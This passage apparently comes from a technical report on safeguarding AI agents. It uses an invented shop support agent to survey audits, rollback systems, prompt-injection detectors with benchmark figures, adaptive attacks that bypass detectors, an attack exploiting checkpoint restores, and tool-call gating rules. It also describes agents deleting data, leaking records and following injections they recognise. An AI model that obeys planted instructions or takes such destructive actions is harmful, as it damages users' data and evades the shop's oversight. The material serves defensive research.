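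The model is hard to deter. It has no money or liberty to lose, and its session may end before anyone opens the log. The shop could tell the agent in its instructions that staff review every deletion. This might make the model more careful, but the model may fail to act on it, as with any other instruction. A developer could train a later model on the logged mistakes, which would correct that model's behaviour but would not deter the agent about to delete account 311.

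The stronger reply is that audits deter the people and companies that deploy agents. In *Trust and Punishment*, a paper on online dealings between strangers, Etalle, den Hartog and Marsh argue that accountability requires some way to make a wrongdoer regret the act. They note that this fails when the parties can vanish, easily return under a new pseudonym or face only light sanctions. An agent's session vanishes routinely, but a company with customers and assets can't disappear as easily. If it expects to be penalized for its agent's mistakes, it has a reason to restrict the agent's credentials, keep backups and test its gates.

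Deterrence of this kind acts on decisions that people make before the run, so it reduces harm mainly by persuading them to install other controls. It is weaker where customers bear most of the loss or where audits are unlikely to find the violation. The person named as responsible also needs real power over the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing this by choosing an actual action and checking whether that person can reject it, stop it, inspect the evidence and, where the control is meant to allow this, reverse the result. An employee who signs the nightly report but has no permission to halt the agent or restore an account can do little in response to the threat of a sanction.

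### Detection time and response time

A simple model shows how much harm a later review can avoid. Let D be the time from the start of the harmful action until a person or program recognises it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) calls the delay between a violation and its detection "audit detection latency". Let R be the further time until someone stops the action or repairs the damage, and let T = D + R.

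Let H(T) be the harm done by time T, and H_total the harm that would have occurred if nobody had intervened. Finally, let r be the share of H(T) that the response reverses. Then:

share of harm avoided = 1 − (1 − r) × H(T) / H_total

The result is above zero only if the harm is still growing at time T or the response can reverse some of it. Three invented cases illustrate this.

In one case, the agent deletes the customer database in four seconds, no backup exists, and an alert arrives after five minutes. The harm is complete before the alert, so H(T) equals H_total. None of it can be reversed, so r is 0 and the share avoided is 0. An alert after ten seconds would also be too late. The shop needs a check that can block the command before it runs, or a backup of the data.

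In another case, an agent starts leaking 360,000 customer records at a steady 1,000 a minute, which would take six hours. Monitoring software raises an alarm after seven minutes, and an engineer revokes the agent's credential three minutes later. By then 10,000 records are out, and r is 0 because nobody can recall them. The share of harm avoided is 1 − 10/360, or about 97 percent. This figure depends on the leak being steady and every record being equally sensitive. If the agent sent an administrator's password in the first minute, stopping the remaining records might avoid very little of the harm.

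The last case is a deletion with a 48-hour recovery window. The agent deletes the database at 9 a.m., an alert arrives at 6 p.m., and an engineer restores all the data by 8 p.m. T is 11 hours, well inside the window. Customers who couldn't use their accounts that day were still harmed, so r is a little below 1. The recovery window has to be longer than the longest period in which nobody is checking alerts. If the agent deletes the database at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody reads the alert until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the data can't be recovered.

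Recovery can also get harder before any formal deadline. *Remediation*, Vanlightly's 2025 article on agents that destroy data, points out that corrupted data can trigger actions in other systems. If an agent changes a price in a shop's database by mistake, the shop can correct the price in seconds, but after an hour it may also have hundreds of orders to cancel.

### How an agent's actions can be undone

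Patil and colleagues proposed that software running an agent should offer "undo" where possible and "damage confinement" elsewhere. Their software could keep a local copy of an email before the agent deletes it, so the user can restore it. It could also group several actions and save the system's state after each group, which takes fewer resources than saving every intermediate state. The agent usually can't unsend an email, so they suggest limiting the possible damage in advance, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it.

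Engineers can provide undo in several ways. A snapshot saves the state of files or a database at one moment. A journal records each change, ideally with the old value, before the system applies it. Delayed deletion hides data and erases it only after a fixed period. One hosting provider switched to this method after an agent destroyed production data. A compensating action offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a payment.

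Disclosing a secret can't be undone, although some disclosures are easier to make harmless than others. The shop can replace a leaked password, but a customer whose home address leaks can't easily move.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides agents' actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each. The shop examples below are invented.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example at the shop |
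|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act freely | Read a ticket |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify | Edit a private note after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Issue a store credit that staff can cancel |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Remove a colleague's access |
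| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act without authorisation | Email a customer |

An action counts as restorable only if the system has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi note that an audit log may meet only the first of these requirements.

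They also labelled 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115 (57 percent) irreversible. These labels are draft judgments. When one author rated 148 of the tools again with AI assistance, about half of the ratings matched the labels, and nearly all of those that differed put the tool in a less recoverable class. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the review gives no reason to think that the changes most of these tools make are easy to undo.

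### Systems that give agents rollback

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can return an agent's whole working environment to an earlier point. It runs the agent's local tools in a sandbox and takes snapshots of the files and running processes there, saving only what has changed. Remote services may not offer snapshots, so Planarian also sits between the agent and the services it supports and records a compensating action for each change. For a database, it saves the original values of the affected rows in the same transaction that changes them. To roll back, it restores the local snapshot and runs the compensating actions.

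The agent also has to know that its earlier changes have been undone, or it may continue as though they were still in place. Planarian gives the agent a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context along with its environment and keeps a memory of what went wrong.

In tests on system and database administration, Planarian added 1 to 3 percent to the time an agent took to finish its tasks. That is a small delay if a mistake could destroy a database. Guo and colleagues also report that an agent playing a Mario game scored 15 times as high when it could return to earlier points in the game, but this measures the value of repeated attempts, not the repair of damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Planarian's remote rollback depends mainly on whether the compensating actions exist and succeed.

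Restoring an agent to an earlier state without undoing its external actions can lead it to repeat them. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent makes a payment and then contacts a service that the recipient controls. The service sends back a malformed response that crashes the agent, and the operator restores it from a checkpoint taken before the payment. The model repeats the payment but generates a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a separate transaction. The paper's survey of 12 agent frameworks found none that ensured each external action would happen exactly once.

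*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured a related failure. It ran each task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault in which a service carried out the agent's request but its confirmation never arrived. Agents completed 84 percent of the normal runs. Among the tasks they could complete normally, they recovered from the fault only 47 percent of the time. When the software simply retried the request, it duplicated the action in 53 percent of trials, for example by charging a customer twice.

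The main experiment used two small open-weight models, but the same gap appeared in follow-up tests with commercial ones. The results also depended heavily on the remote service. Sah and colleagues attached a unique key to each request so that the service could detect repeats. On the three tasks whose services supported these keys, every agent that could do the task normally also recovered from the fault without creating duplicates. Where a service ignored the keys and had no other protection, retries still caused duplicates. A shop that relies on recovery therefore has to check both its agent and the services the agent uses.

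A rollback can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later legitimate edit, and then undid the agent's change in different ways. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. A method that compared the versions kept the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and stopped when they were on the same line. At the shop, restoring last night's database would bring back account 311 but erase today's orders, so the staff would do better to restore only the missing rows.

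There is little evidence on how well recovery works in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. None reported how often recovery succeeded after data became corrupted or what resources it required. *Planarian* and *UndoBench*, which appeared later, provide some numbers, but from experiments rather than companies' production systems.

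Vanlightly adds that the agent may be the wrong one to make the repair. If it deleted files because it treated a failed command as successful, it will plan the recovery from the same error. It should also be unable to alter the backups, since a mistaken command could otherwise destroy both the data and the backups.

Undo therefore requires checking before the action whether it can be reversed, which is separate from checking whether it is right. Povey's system refused operations that had no compensating transaction. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, the software withheld the agent's edit whenever it couldn't save the earlier version. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that works out a recovery sequence for a person to inspect before approving the agent's call.

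This gives the shop another way to handle the mistaken deletion in step 4. A gate that protects recovery only has to confirm that the database has saved the rows and will keep them for long enough, without checking whether the accounts contain orders or which rule applies. It would let the mistaken deletion through, and the staff could restore account 311 after reading the nightly report. The same gate would have to stop the confirmation email in step 5 or ask a person to approve it, because the shop can't take back an email once it is sent.

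## Experiments on screening inputs before the model reads them

The shop can try to prevent a harmful email by stopping a hostile ticket before the agent reads it. Developers usually do this with a detector, a program that sits between the agent's tools and its model. When the harness fetches ticket 4812 in step 2, it passes the text to the detector, which returns a score for how likely the text is to contain planted instructions. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness drops the text, or stops the run and asks a person what to do. Otherwise it adds the text to the prompt. A developer can add a detector without changing the agent or the model, so this is one of the easiest defences to deploy.

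Most detectors are small classifiers that learn from labelled examples of hostile and harmless text. The alternative is a judge, a general-purpose language model that answers a written question about the text, such as whether a tool's output tries to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. A judge needs no special training and can take the user's request into account, but usually takes more computation per text.

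Both kinds of detector can miss hostile texts and flag harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of hostile texts that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text raises both rates. A detector that flagged everything would have a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate.

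### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

Developers often choose a detector by its scores on public benchmarks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) examined whether those scores predict how a detector performs inside an agent. Liu ran fifteen detectors and two judges on three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles email, travel, banking and workplace chat. τ-bench simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline, so it is the closest of the three to the shop. BIPIA contains emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted, but no tool outputs from an agent.

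Liu first needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. The agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench supply the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and saved what the tools returned. This gave 339 harmless outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output hostile if it differed from the clean version. An earlier method, which searched each output for the planted text, had mislabelled many hostile outputs as harmless because AgentDojo changes the line breaks before the agent sees the text.

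To compare detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of the harmless texts in a benchmark, then measured the share of attacks it caught. The last three columns below give those rates. In the first two columns, each detector runs at its default threshold, and a task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
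|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
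| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge (Llama 3.1 8B) | not reported | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A developer who chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which caught 95.1 percent of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1 percent of those in AgentDojo. This mistake is realistic, since a 2025 Mozilla.ai comparison cited by Liu used BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. Across the fifteen detectors, the BIPIA and AgentDojo rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means identical order. Even the two agent benchmarks agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.28.

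At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73 percent of AgentDojo's attacks but also flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs in the same test. In one task, the agent has to change a password, and the tool it uses returns a short message confirming the change. PIGuard gave that message the maximum score, 1.00. Because harmless confirmations can score this high, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also lets nearly all the attacks through.

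False-positive rates were more predictable. At default thresholds they ranged from zero to over 90 percent, but detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo generally did so on τ-bench too, with a rank correlation of 0.67. False-positive rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to these rates. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5 percent of ordinary web pages but 66.9 percent of harmless τ-bench outputs. Before deploying a detector, the shop could easily measure its false-positive rate by running it on the shop's own past tickets and query results and counting the alarms.

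### Why the form of the training data mattered

Enough is published about the training data of PIGuard and Horizon-Labs that Liu was able to search it for benchmark material. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including full emails and tables with attacks inserted. Liu tested PIGuard only on BIPIA attacks that weren't in this data, but those attacks came from the same source and were placed in the same kinds of document. The 95.1 percent therefore measures how well PIGuard recognises material much like its training data.

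Liu also compared how well PIGuard caught attacks it had seen in training and attacks it had not. The attacks planted in τ-bench came from a collection of 62, and PIGuard's training data included 53 of them as short standalone prompts. In τ-bench, they appeared inside product records. PIGuard caught 52.1 percent of the outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8 percent of those with new attacks, so having seen the wording didn't help when the form was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu found none of the three benchmarks' attacks in the five training datasets searched, although the search could find only exact copies.

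Formatting also affects false alarms. AgentDojo returns records with field labels such as "message:". When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0 to 6.7 percent, and its detection rate barely changed. At the 1 percent setting, however, PIGuard still caught only 3 percent of the attacks, so removing the labels did little to help it distinguish attacks from harmless inputs.

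The judges fell between the extremes, catching 54 to 78 percent of attacks on the agent benchmarks. They did badly on BIPIA, possibly because Liu's question was about unrequested actions, whereas many BIPIA attacks are meant to change the model's answer. Nearly every approach also missed most attacks that inject an unrelated, harmless task. Apart from PIGuard, the best detector caught 39 percent of these. Such attacks may do little damage, but the misses show how much a detector's coverage depends on the examples or question its developer chose.

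Liu's detection rates are probably higher than the same detectors would achieve in real use. The attacks were fixed, and Liu set each threshold using the harmless texts from the test, whereas a company has to set its threshold in advance. The tools were also simulated, and real web pages and database responses are messier. The large gaps between detectors are more reliable than any single detection rate.

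### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Customers sometimes write messages that look like injections. Someone might ask the shop to ignore an earlier message and close the other account instead. The support agent should act on that request, even though it is an instruction to disregard something.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on 872 harmless prompts from public conversation datasets, selected because they mention security, instructions or the workings of AI models. The best detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data, but it blocked 31 percent of these harmless prompts. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Shire and Kim chose prompts likely to trigger false alarms, so the 31 percent isn't an estimate for everyday traffic, but a company whose customers discuss software or security would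 receive many similar prompts.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds on the three detectors they had trained, and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10 percent of these prompts. On a larger set that included prompts written for the study, the best detector gave about a third of the harmless texts a score of 0.9 or more, so a slightly higher threshold would have made little difference.

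They also tried adding harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data. The false-positive rate fell from 48 to 0.1 percent on similar prompts that researchers had written, but it barely changed on the prompts from public datasets, going from 31.4 to 31.0 percent. This fits Liu's finding, since in both studies training helped mostly on text that resembled the training examples. Shire and Kim didn't test whether adding examples from the public datasets would have helped.

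Long documents can make a detector fail completely. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long documents in three tasks: reviewing papers, screening résumés and summarising emails. Two detectors flagged every document, and two flagged none. Another, PIShield, raised no false alarms but missed between 34 and 85 percent of the attacks, depending on the task. The tests used one style of attack on synthetic documents, so the figures may not carry over to other attacks. A detector that gives every document the same verdict cannot distinguish attacks from safe documents, so organisations whose agents read long email threads should test for this failure.

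### Rare attacks and long tasks

Because most of what an agent reads is harmless, a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate can still raise more false alarms than it catches attacks. Suppose the shop's support agent reads 10,000 tool outputs in a month, and 10 of them contain injections. On AgentDojo, Horizon-Labs caught 82.2 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false-positive rate. At those rates, a detector would catch about 8 of the shop's 10 injections and flag about 100 harmless outputs.

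- Of the 10 hostile outputs, the detector flags 10 × 0.822, or about 8.
- Of the 9,990 harmless outputs, it flags 9,990 × 0.01, or about 100.

The shop gets about 108 alarms, of which 8, or roughly one in thirteen, are real. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08 percent. Shire and Kim similarly calculated that if one input in 1,000 were an attack, only 7 percent of their best detector's alarms would be correct, despite its F1 score above 0.98.

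If an employee can review an alarm in two minutes, the 108 alarms take under four hours a month, which may be worthwhile to stop eight attempts to steal the customer list. The false alarms do much more harm if the harness drops every flagged text automatically, because about 100 legitimate pieces of work then fail or continue with information missing. Employees who see twelve false alarms for every real one may also start to dismiss alarms without looking.

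False alarms also accumulate over a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless outputs and the detector has a 1 percent chance of flagging each, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. To lower that to 1 percent, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05 percent per output.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is only roughly true. Liu's AgentDojo tasks had an average of three or four outputs, and PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent of the harmless outputs. If errors were independent and every task were of average length, PIGuard would have blocked about 70 percent of tasks, but it blocked 59.8 percent. Errors tend to cluster because a detector that wrongly flags one confirmation message will probably flag the next one too. Clustering leaves some tasks with no false alarms, but the shop's agent may fail every time at one particular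 kind of task.

At a detection rate of 82.2 percent, again assuming independence, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one of ten hostile tickets gets through.

Some detectors may have false-positive rates below 1 percent. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs at its default threshold, but a detector with a rate of nearly 1 percent could also flag none in a sample of that size. On τ-bench, Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7 percent. An organization that needs a rate below 0.1 percent has to test thousands of its own harmless outputs to find out whether a detector achieves it.

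### Injections found on real websites

Researchers wrote the attacks in Liu's benchmarks, and real attackers may write differently. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Purdue University and the AI search company Perplexity, built a benchmark mainly from injections on live websites. They started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept those that an existing classifier had flagged and a sample of others that matched a list of suspicious patterns. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 pages. Three language models then voted twice each on whether a page contained a working injection, and 58,036 pages (5.3 percent) received the required four votes out of six.

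That percentage roughly indicates how detectors behave in use. The original classifier flagged about 603,000 pages. Even if those pages included every confirmed injection, about nine in ten of the flags would have failed the later vote. This figure is approximate because the vote may have rejected some real attacks, but it is consistent with the base-rate arithmetic.

The finished benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, each consisting of a page with an injection and a copy without it. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a live website. Chen and colleagues rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy but left the injections unchanged. The pairing prevents a detector from scoring well merely by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain kinds of site.

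The researchers gave sixteen general-purpose models the same detection instructions and tested them on three text versions of each page. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 scores, but it flagged 14 to 15 percent of the harmless pages. GPT-5.5 flagged 19 to 21 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 21 to 28 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 to 5 percent, but its overall F1 was lower. A frontier model used as a judge would therefore often interrupt an agent, unless the developer found better instructions.

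Chen and colleagues also trained their own text detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which has 0.8 billion parameters. It had a higher F1 than any general-purpose model they tested and cost about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with roughly $19 to $181 for the frontier models. It flagged 1.35 percent of harmless pages in their original HTML, but 7.40 percent of the same pages in Markdown, a simplified text format. Developers therefore have to test a detector on the format the agent reads.

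The small detector had a considerable advantage because it had trained on 29,500 pairs from the same benchmark. Liu's results suggest that it would do worse on text of another form, such as the shop's database records. Perplexity's classifier or pattern list had flagged every live-website injection in the benchmark, so the benchmark can't show how often a detector misses attacks that neither would catch.

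### Models that recognise an attack and follow it anyway

A separate detector may still be useful when a model can recognise injections, because the model may follow them anyway. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen of the models in two ways. In one test, a model read a page and reported whether it contained an injection. In the other, the same model carried out a user's task on that page. In 74.15 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the detection test.

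Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20 percent of pages, compared with under 2 percent for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Partial compliance, such as using an answer format specified on the page, counted as following the injection. The attackers achieved their full goals much less often. In another experiment on a sample of the same benchmark, the original injections fully succeeded against Sonnet 5 on about 2 percent of tasks.

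The result is a good argument for a separate blocking check. A model working on a task may not check whether a page is hostile, even though it would answer correctly when asked. A harness can ask a judge model in a separate call and withhold the page if the answer is yes. The drawback is that the judge also flags harmless pages, at least a fifth of them in Sonnet 5's case.

### Attackers who revise their attacks

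All the detection rates so far come from fixed attacks, but a real attacker can change a message that fails and try again. Researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to the defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against injections and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to make a model break its rules). Most of these defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers bypassed most of them more than 90 percent of the time, using automated searches and a competition with over 500 participants.

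Four of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested were detectors. Adaptive attacks succeeded over 90 percent of the time against ProtectAI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 percent of the time against PIGuard. The automated search had access to the detector's score after each attempt, a large advantage that many real attackers would lack. Combining several detectors didn't fix the weakness. The researchers still considered detectors useful as one part of a defence, because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks.

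Newer models and detectors are still vulnerable to attackers who revise their injections. Chen and colleagues took 1,024 tasks from BrowseSafe++ and let an automated attacker make up to 64 attempts at each, with feedback from the agent after every failure. The original injections had succeeded on 0.5 to 4 percent of tasks, depending on the agent. After revision, attacks succeeded on 78.79 percent on average across seven agents, ranging from 31 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95 percent for Kimi K2. Attacks that had to change something, rather than only alter the agent's answer, succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 8 percent of the relevant tasks.

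None of those seven agents had a detector, so the 78.79 percent figure is for unprotected agents. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page before the agent read it.

| Outcome, as a share of 1,024 tasks | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
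| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Agent completes the task when there is no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53 percent of the original injection pages. It reduced the success rate of unrevised attacks by about two-thirds, but reduced the rate for attacks allowed 64 attempts by only a tenth. It also lowered the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed by more than six percentage points. Few of the unrevised attacks succeeded even without the detector, so a company that considered only those attacks and the drop in completed tasks might wonder whether the detector was worth having.

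The detector's value depends largely on how many attempts an attacker gets and what the attacker learns from each. The automated attacker worked in a sandbox that reset after every failure, and the detector raised its average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, counting each unsuccessful search as 64. At the shop, an outsider would have to file dozens of similar tickets and would see only the agent's replies. A detector can therefore help by slowing an attacker down, if someone at the shop watches the records for repeated failures.

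These experiments are evidence about particular detectors. Unlike the theorem on fast prompt filters, they don't prove a general limit.

In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) describe a filter that keeps the text most relevant to the user's question instead of looking for attacks, which may make it harder to evade. They report that it was the only defence in their comparison that stayed usable against a fully adaptive attacker, and that it also worked on injected tool outputs. Three of their four test sets involved answering questions from documents, where a small part of the text usually contains the answer. Filtering is harder for a support agent, because it may not be obvious in advance which part of a ticket matters. An attacker could also make hostile text relevant to the task.

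A detector can also improve by using the attacks it misses. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that catches jailbreaks in users' prompts, not injections in tool outputs. It checks both the prompt and the model's response. When the response check catches an attack that the prompt check missed, the system stores that prompt as an example for the future. The system started with no examples, and its detection rate rose from 3 to 80 percent after an average of 90 hostile prompts. The target models were old and had weak protections of their own, but the method illustrates how a record of failures can improve a check that runs beforehand, provided a later check catches those failures.

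### Hostile text that contains no instructions

Detectors mostly look for text that tells the model to do something, but an attacker can also mislead an agent by stating something false. *Beyond Instruction Override*, by Amazon researchers Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), describes a refund dispute in which the user asks the agent to settle a claim using the platform's order record. The record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives $1,074.99. If the agent accepts the higher figure, it pays out too much while still doing the task it was given.

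Zhang and colleagues count text as an injection, whatever its wording, if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. For example, a buyer may say why they want a refund, but the order record determines the amount. A lie about the reason is ordinary misinformation, and catching it usually takes independent evidence.

One experiment used 90 cases in office work, software development and online marketplaces, with attacks that aimed at the same harmful result in different ways. Some stated a goal for the agent to pursue, while others gave it a false fact or a false reading of something it had seen. Against a defence that detects and removes injections, attacks that stated a goal succeeded 2.4 percent of the time, those that gave a false reading 9.5 percent, and those that gave a false fact 12.1 percent. These rates aren't high, but attacks that gave a false fact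 succeeded about five times as often as those that stated a goal, so a test using only stated goals would have made the defence look more effective than it was.

A filter based on relevance has no obvious advantage here, since a false refund amount is highly relevant to a refund dispute. To reject the amount, the screening system would need a rule that the order record takes precedence over the buyer's claim. The shop could supply that rule, but the system would then catch the false amount more by checking it against the record than by recognising suspicious text.

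### Harm that begins with harmless inputs

Even a perfect detector can't prevent a harmful action that no hostile text caused. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such actions in agents that operate a computer. One task was to set up a user account with limited access to a server. Neither the request nor anything on the computer was hostile, but after a small and still harmless change to the wording, the agent enabled password login for the whole server, which weakened its security.

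Their software generated variations of ordinary tasks, ran them and refined the wording to make harmful behaviour more likely, while keeping the requests realistic and benign. It elicited harmful behaviour from Claude Haiku 4.5 in up to 72.5 percent of the starting variations for operating-system tasks. This figure is a poor guide to how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because the software was searching for failures. But harmless wording can lead to serious damage, and a detector that worked correctly would have passed all of these requests. Agents have also destroyed companies' production data without any hostile input.

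Jones and colleagues also count sequences of steps that look harmless one by one but are unsafe together. At the shop, one ticket might ask the agent to change the email address on an account, and another might ask for a password-reset link a day later. Both requests are common, but together they could give a stranger control of the account. The detectors that Shire and Kim study score each input separately and store nothing between requests, so they cannot connect the two tickets. A detector that processed the whole history could do better, but it would have to assess a plan of action instead of a piece of text.

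The mistaken deletion in step 4 is simpler because everything the agent read was harmless. The first sign of trouble is the agent's request to delete both accounts, which it writes after the last input check has finished.

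## Experiments on checking tool calls before they run

When the agent asks to delete both of the customer's accounts, the harness receives a tool name and a set of arguments. A tool-call gate can compare that request with the live database before anything changes, regardless of why the agent made it.

A gate takes the tool's name, the arguments, the current state of the system and a policy, and returns allow, deny or ask. "Ask" holds the call for a person to decide. The state can include earlier events in the run as well as the contents of the database.

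### Two rules for the support agent

Suppose the shop wants to prevent bulk deletions and keep customer data from leaving by email. It could write these rules:

```
DENY  delete_accounts(filter)
      if more than one account matches the filter

ASK   send_email(to, body)
      if the agent has queried the customer database in this run
      and "to" is outside the shop
      and "to" is not an approved recipient
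```

An address counts as approved if the shop had it on file for the ticket's customer when the run began. The gate allows all other calls to the agent's listed tools and denies calls to unlisted tools. The table shows how the rules apply to the support run and to some calls that could go wrong.

| Proposed call | What the gate finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch ticket 4812 | No rule applies | Allow |
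| Query the customer's accounts | No rule applies; the gate records the query | Allow |
| Delete account 907 | One account matches | Allow |
| Delete every account under the customer's email address | Two accounts match | Deny |
| Email the customer at the address on file | Approved recipient | Allow |
| Email the customer list to a stranger | Recipient not approved | Ask |
| Delete account 311 | One account matches | Allow |

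The rules stop the bulk deletion and hold the email to a stranger without blocking the legitimate work. But the call in the last row would still destroy six years of orders, because the deletion rule checks only the number of accounts, not their contents. The shop needs another rule for accounts with orders.

The email rule has a gap too. An attacker who files a ticket from a real customer account has an approved address and could ask the agent to send the customer list there. The definition of "approved" also needs care. If it covered any address mentioned in the ticket, the attacker could write one in. If the gate looked up the address just before sending, the attacker could first ask the agent to change it.

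### Calls, history and influence

The deletion rule needs only the proposed call and the database. Rules like this are easy to write and test, but they miss harm that builds up over several calls. After the denial, the agent could delete account 907 and then account 311, and the rule would allow both calls because each matches only one account. To prevent this, the gate has to count deletions over the whole run.

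*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for coding agents that uses much more of the history. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a confidential list of servers over the report, and runs the same upload command again. A check based only on the command would have to treat both uploads alike. Tether allows the first and denies the second because it keeps a sensitivity label for each file. Copying the list gives the report the list's label, and a rule forbids uploading any file that isn't public.

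Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents, some of which included deliberate sabotage. Among the runs whose actions Tether can model, it blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent. Some of the false alarms came from searches through every file on the machine, which made Tether treat the agent as having read secrets. The researchers refined the policy partly by running it on benchmark traces, so it would probably make more mistakes on new tasks.

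The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* records which messages and tool results could have influenced each call. Its policies are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. One rule reads:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This rule denies an action that sends something outside if both untrusted input and secret data influenced it. An event counts as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event, so the rule can follow influence through any number of steps. At the shop, it would stop an email that depended on both a hostile ticket and the customer list. It would also stop the legitimate confirmation, which depends on a ticket and a customer record, unless the shop made an exception for approved recipients.

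The system treats a model's output as depending on every message in its prompt, so for a single agent with one long conversation, "influenced by" means almost the same as "came after". The distinction matters more when several agents work together, because a secret that one agent reads affects another only if a chain of messages connects them. In tests on a drug-safety system with five agents, agents restricted only by prompt instructions made 40 unauthorised requests for US drug-label data over 15 runs. The gate prevented all of these requests, and the drug-safety system still answered correctly in every run.

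Two policies gave nearly equal protection against attacks, but one let the agent finish almost twice as many harmless tasks. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using a prompt that repeated the user's request after tool outputs. Without checks on tool calls, attacks succeeded 14.1 percent of the time and the agent completed 83.7 percent of harmless tasks. A policy that forbade consequential calls after the agent had read untrusted content reduced those figures to 0.6 and 33.2 percent. A policy that checked whether the user had requested each action, and where its target came from, reduced them to 0.9 and 62.5 percent.

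In a separate customer-service test, the median policy decision took less than a millisecond. On AgentDojo, the second policy still raised the average run time from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds, partly because an agent often has to call the model again after a tool call is denied.

### Gates that help agents finish their tasks

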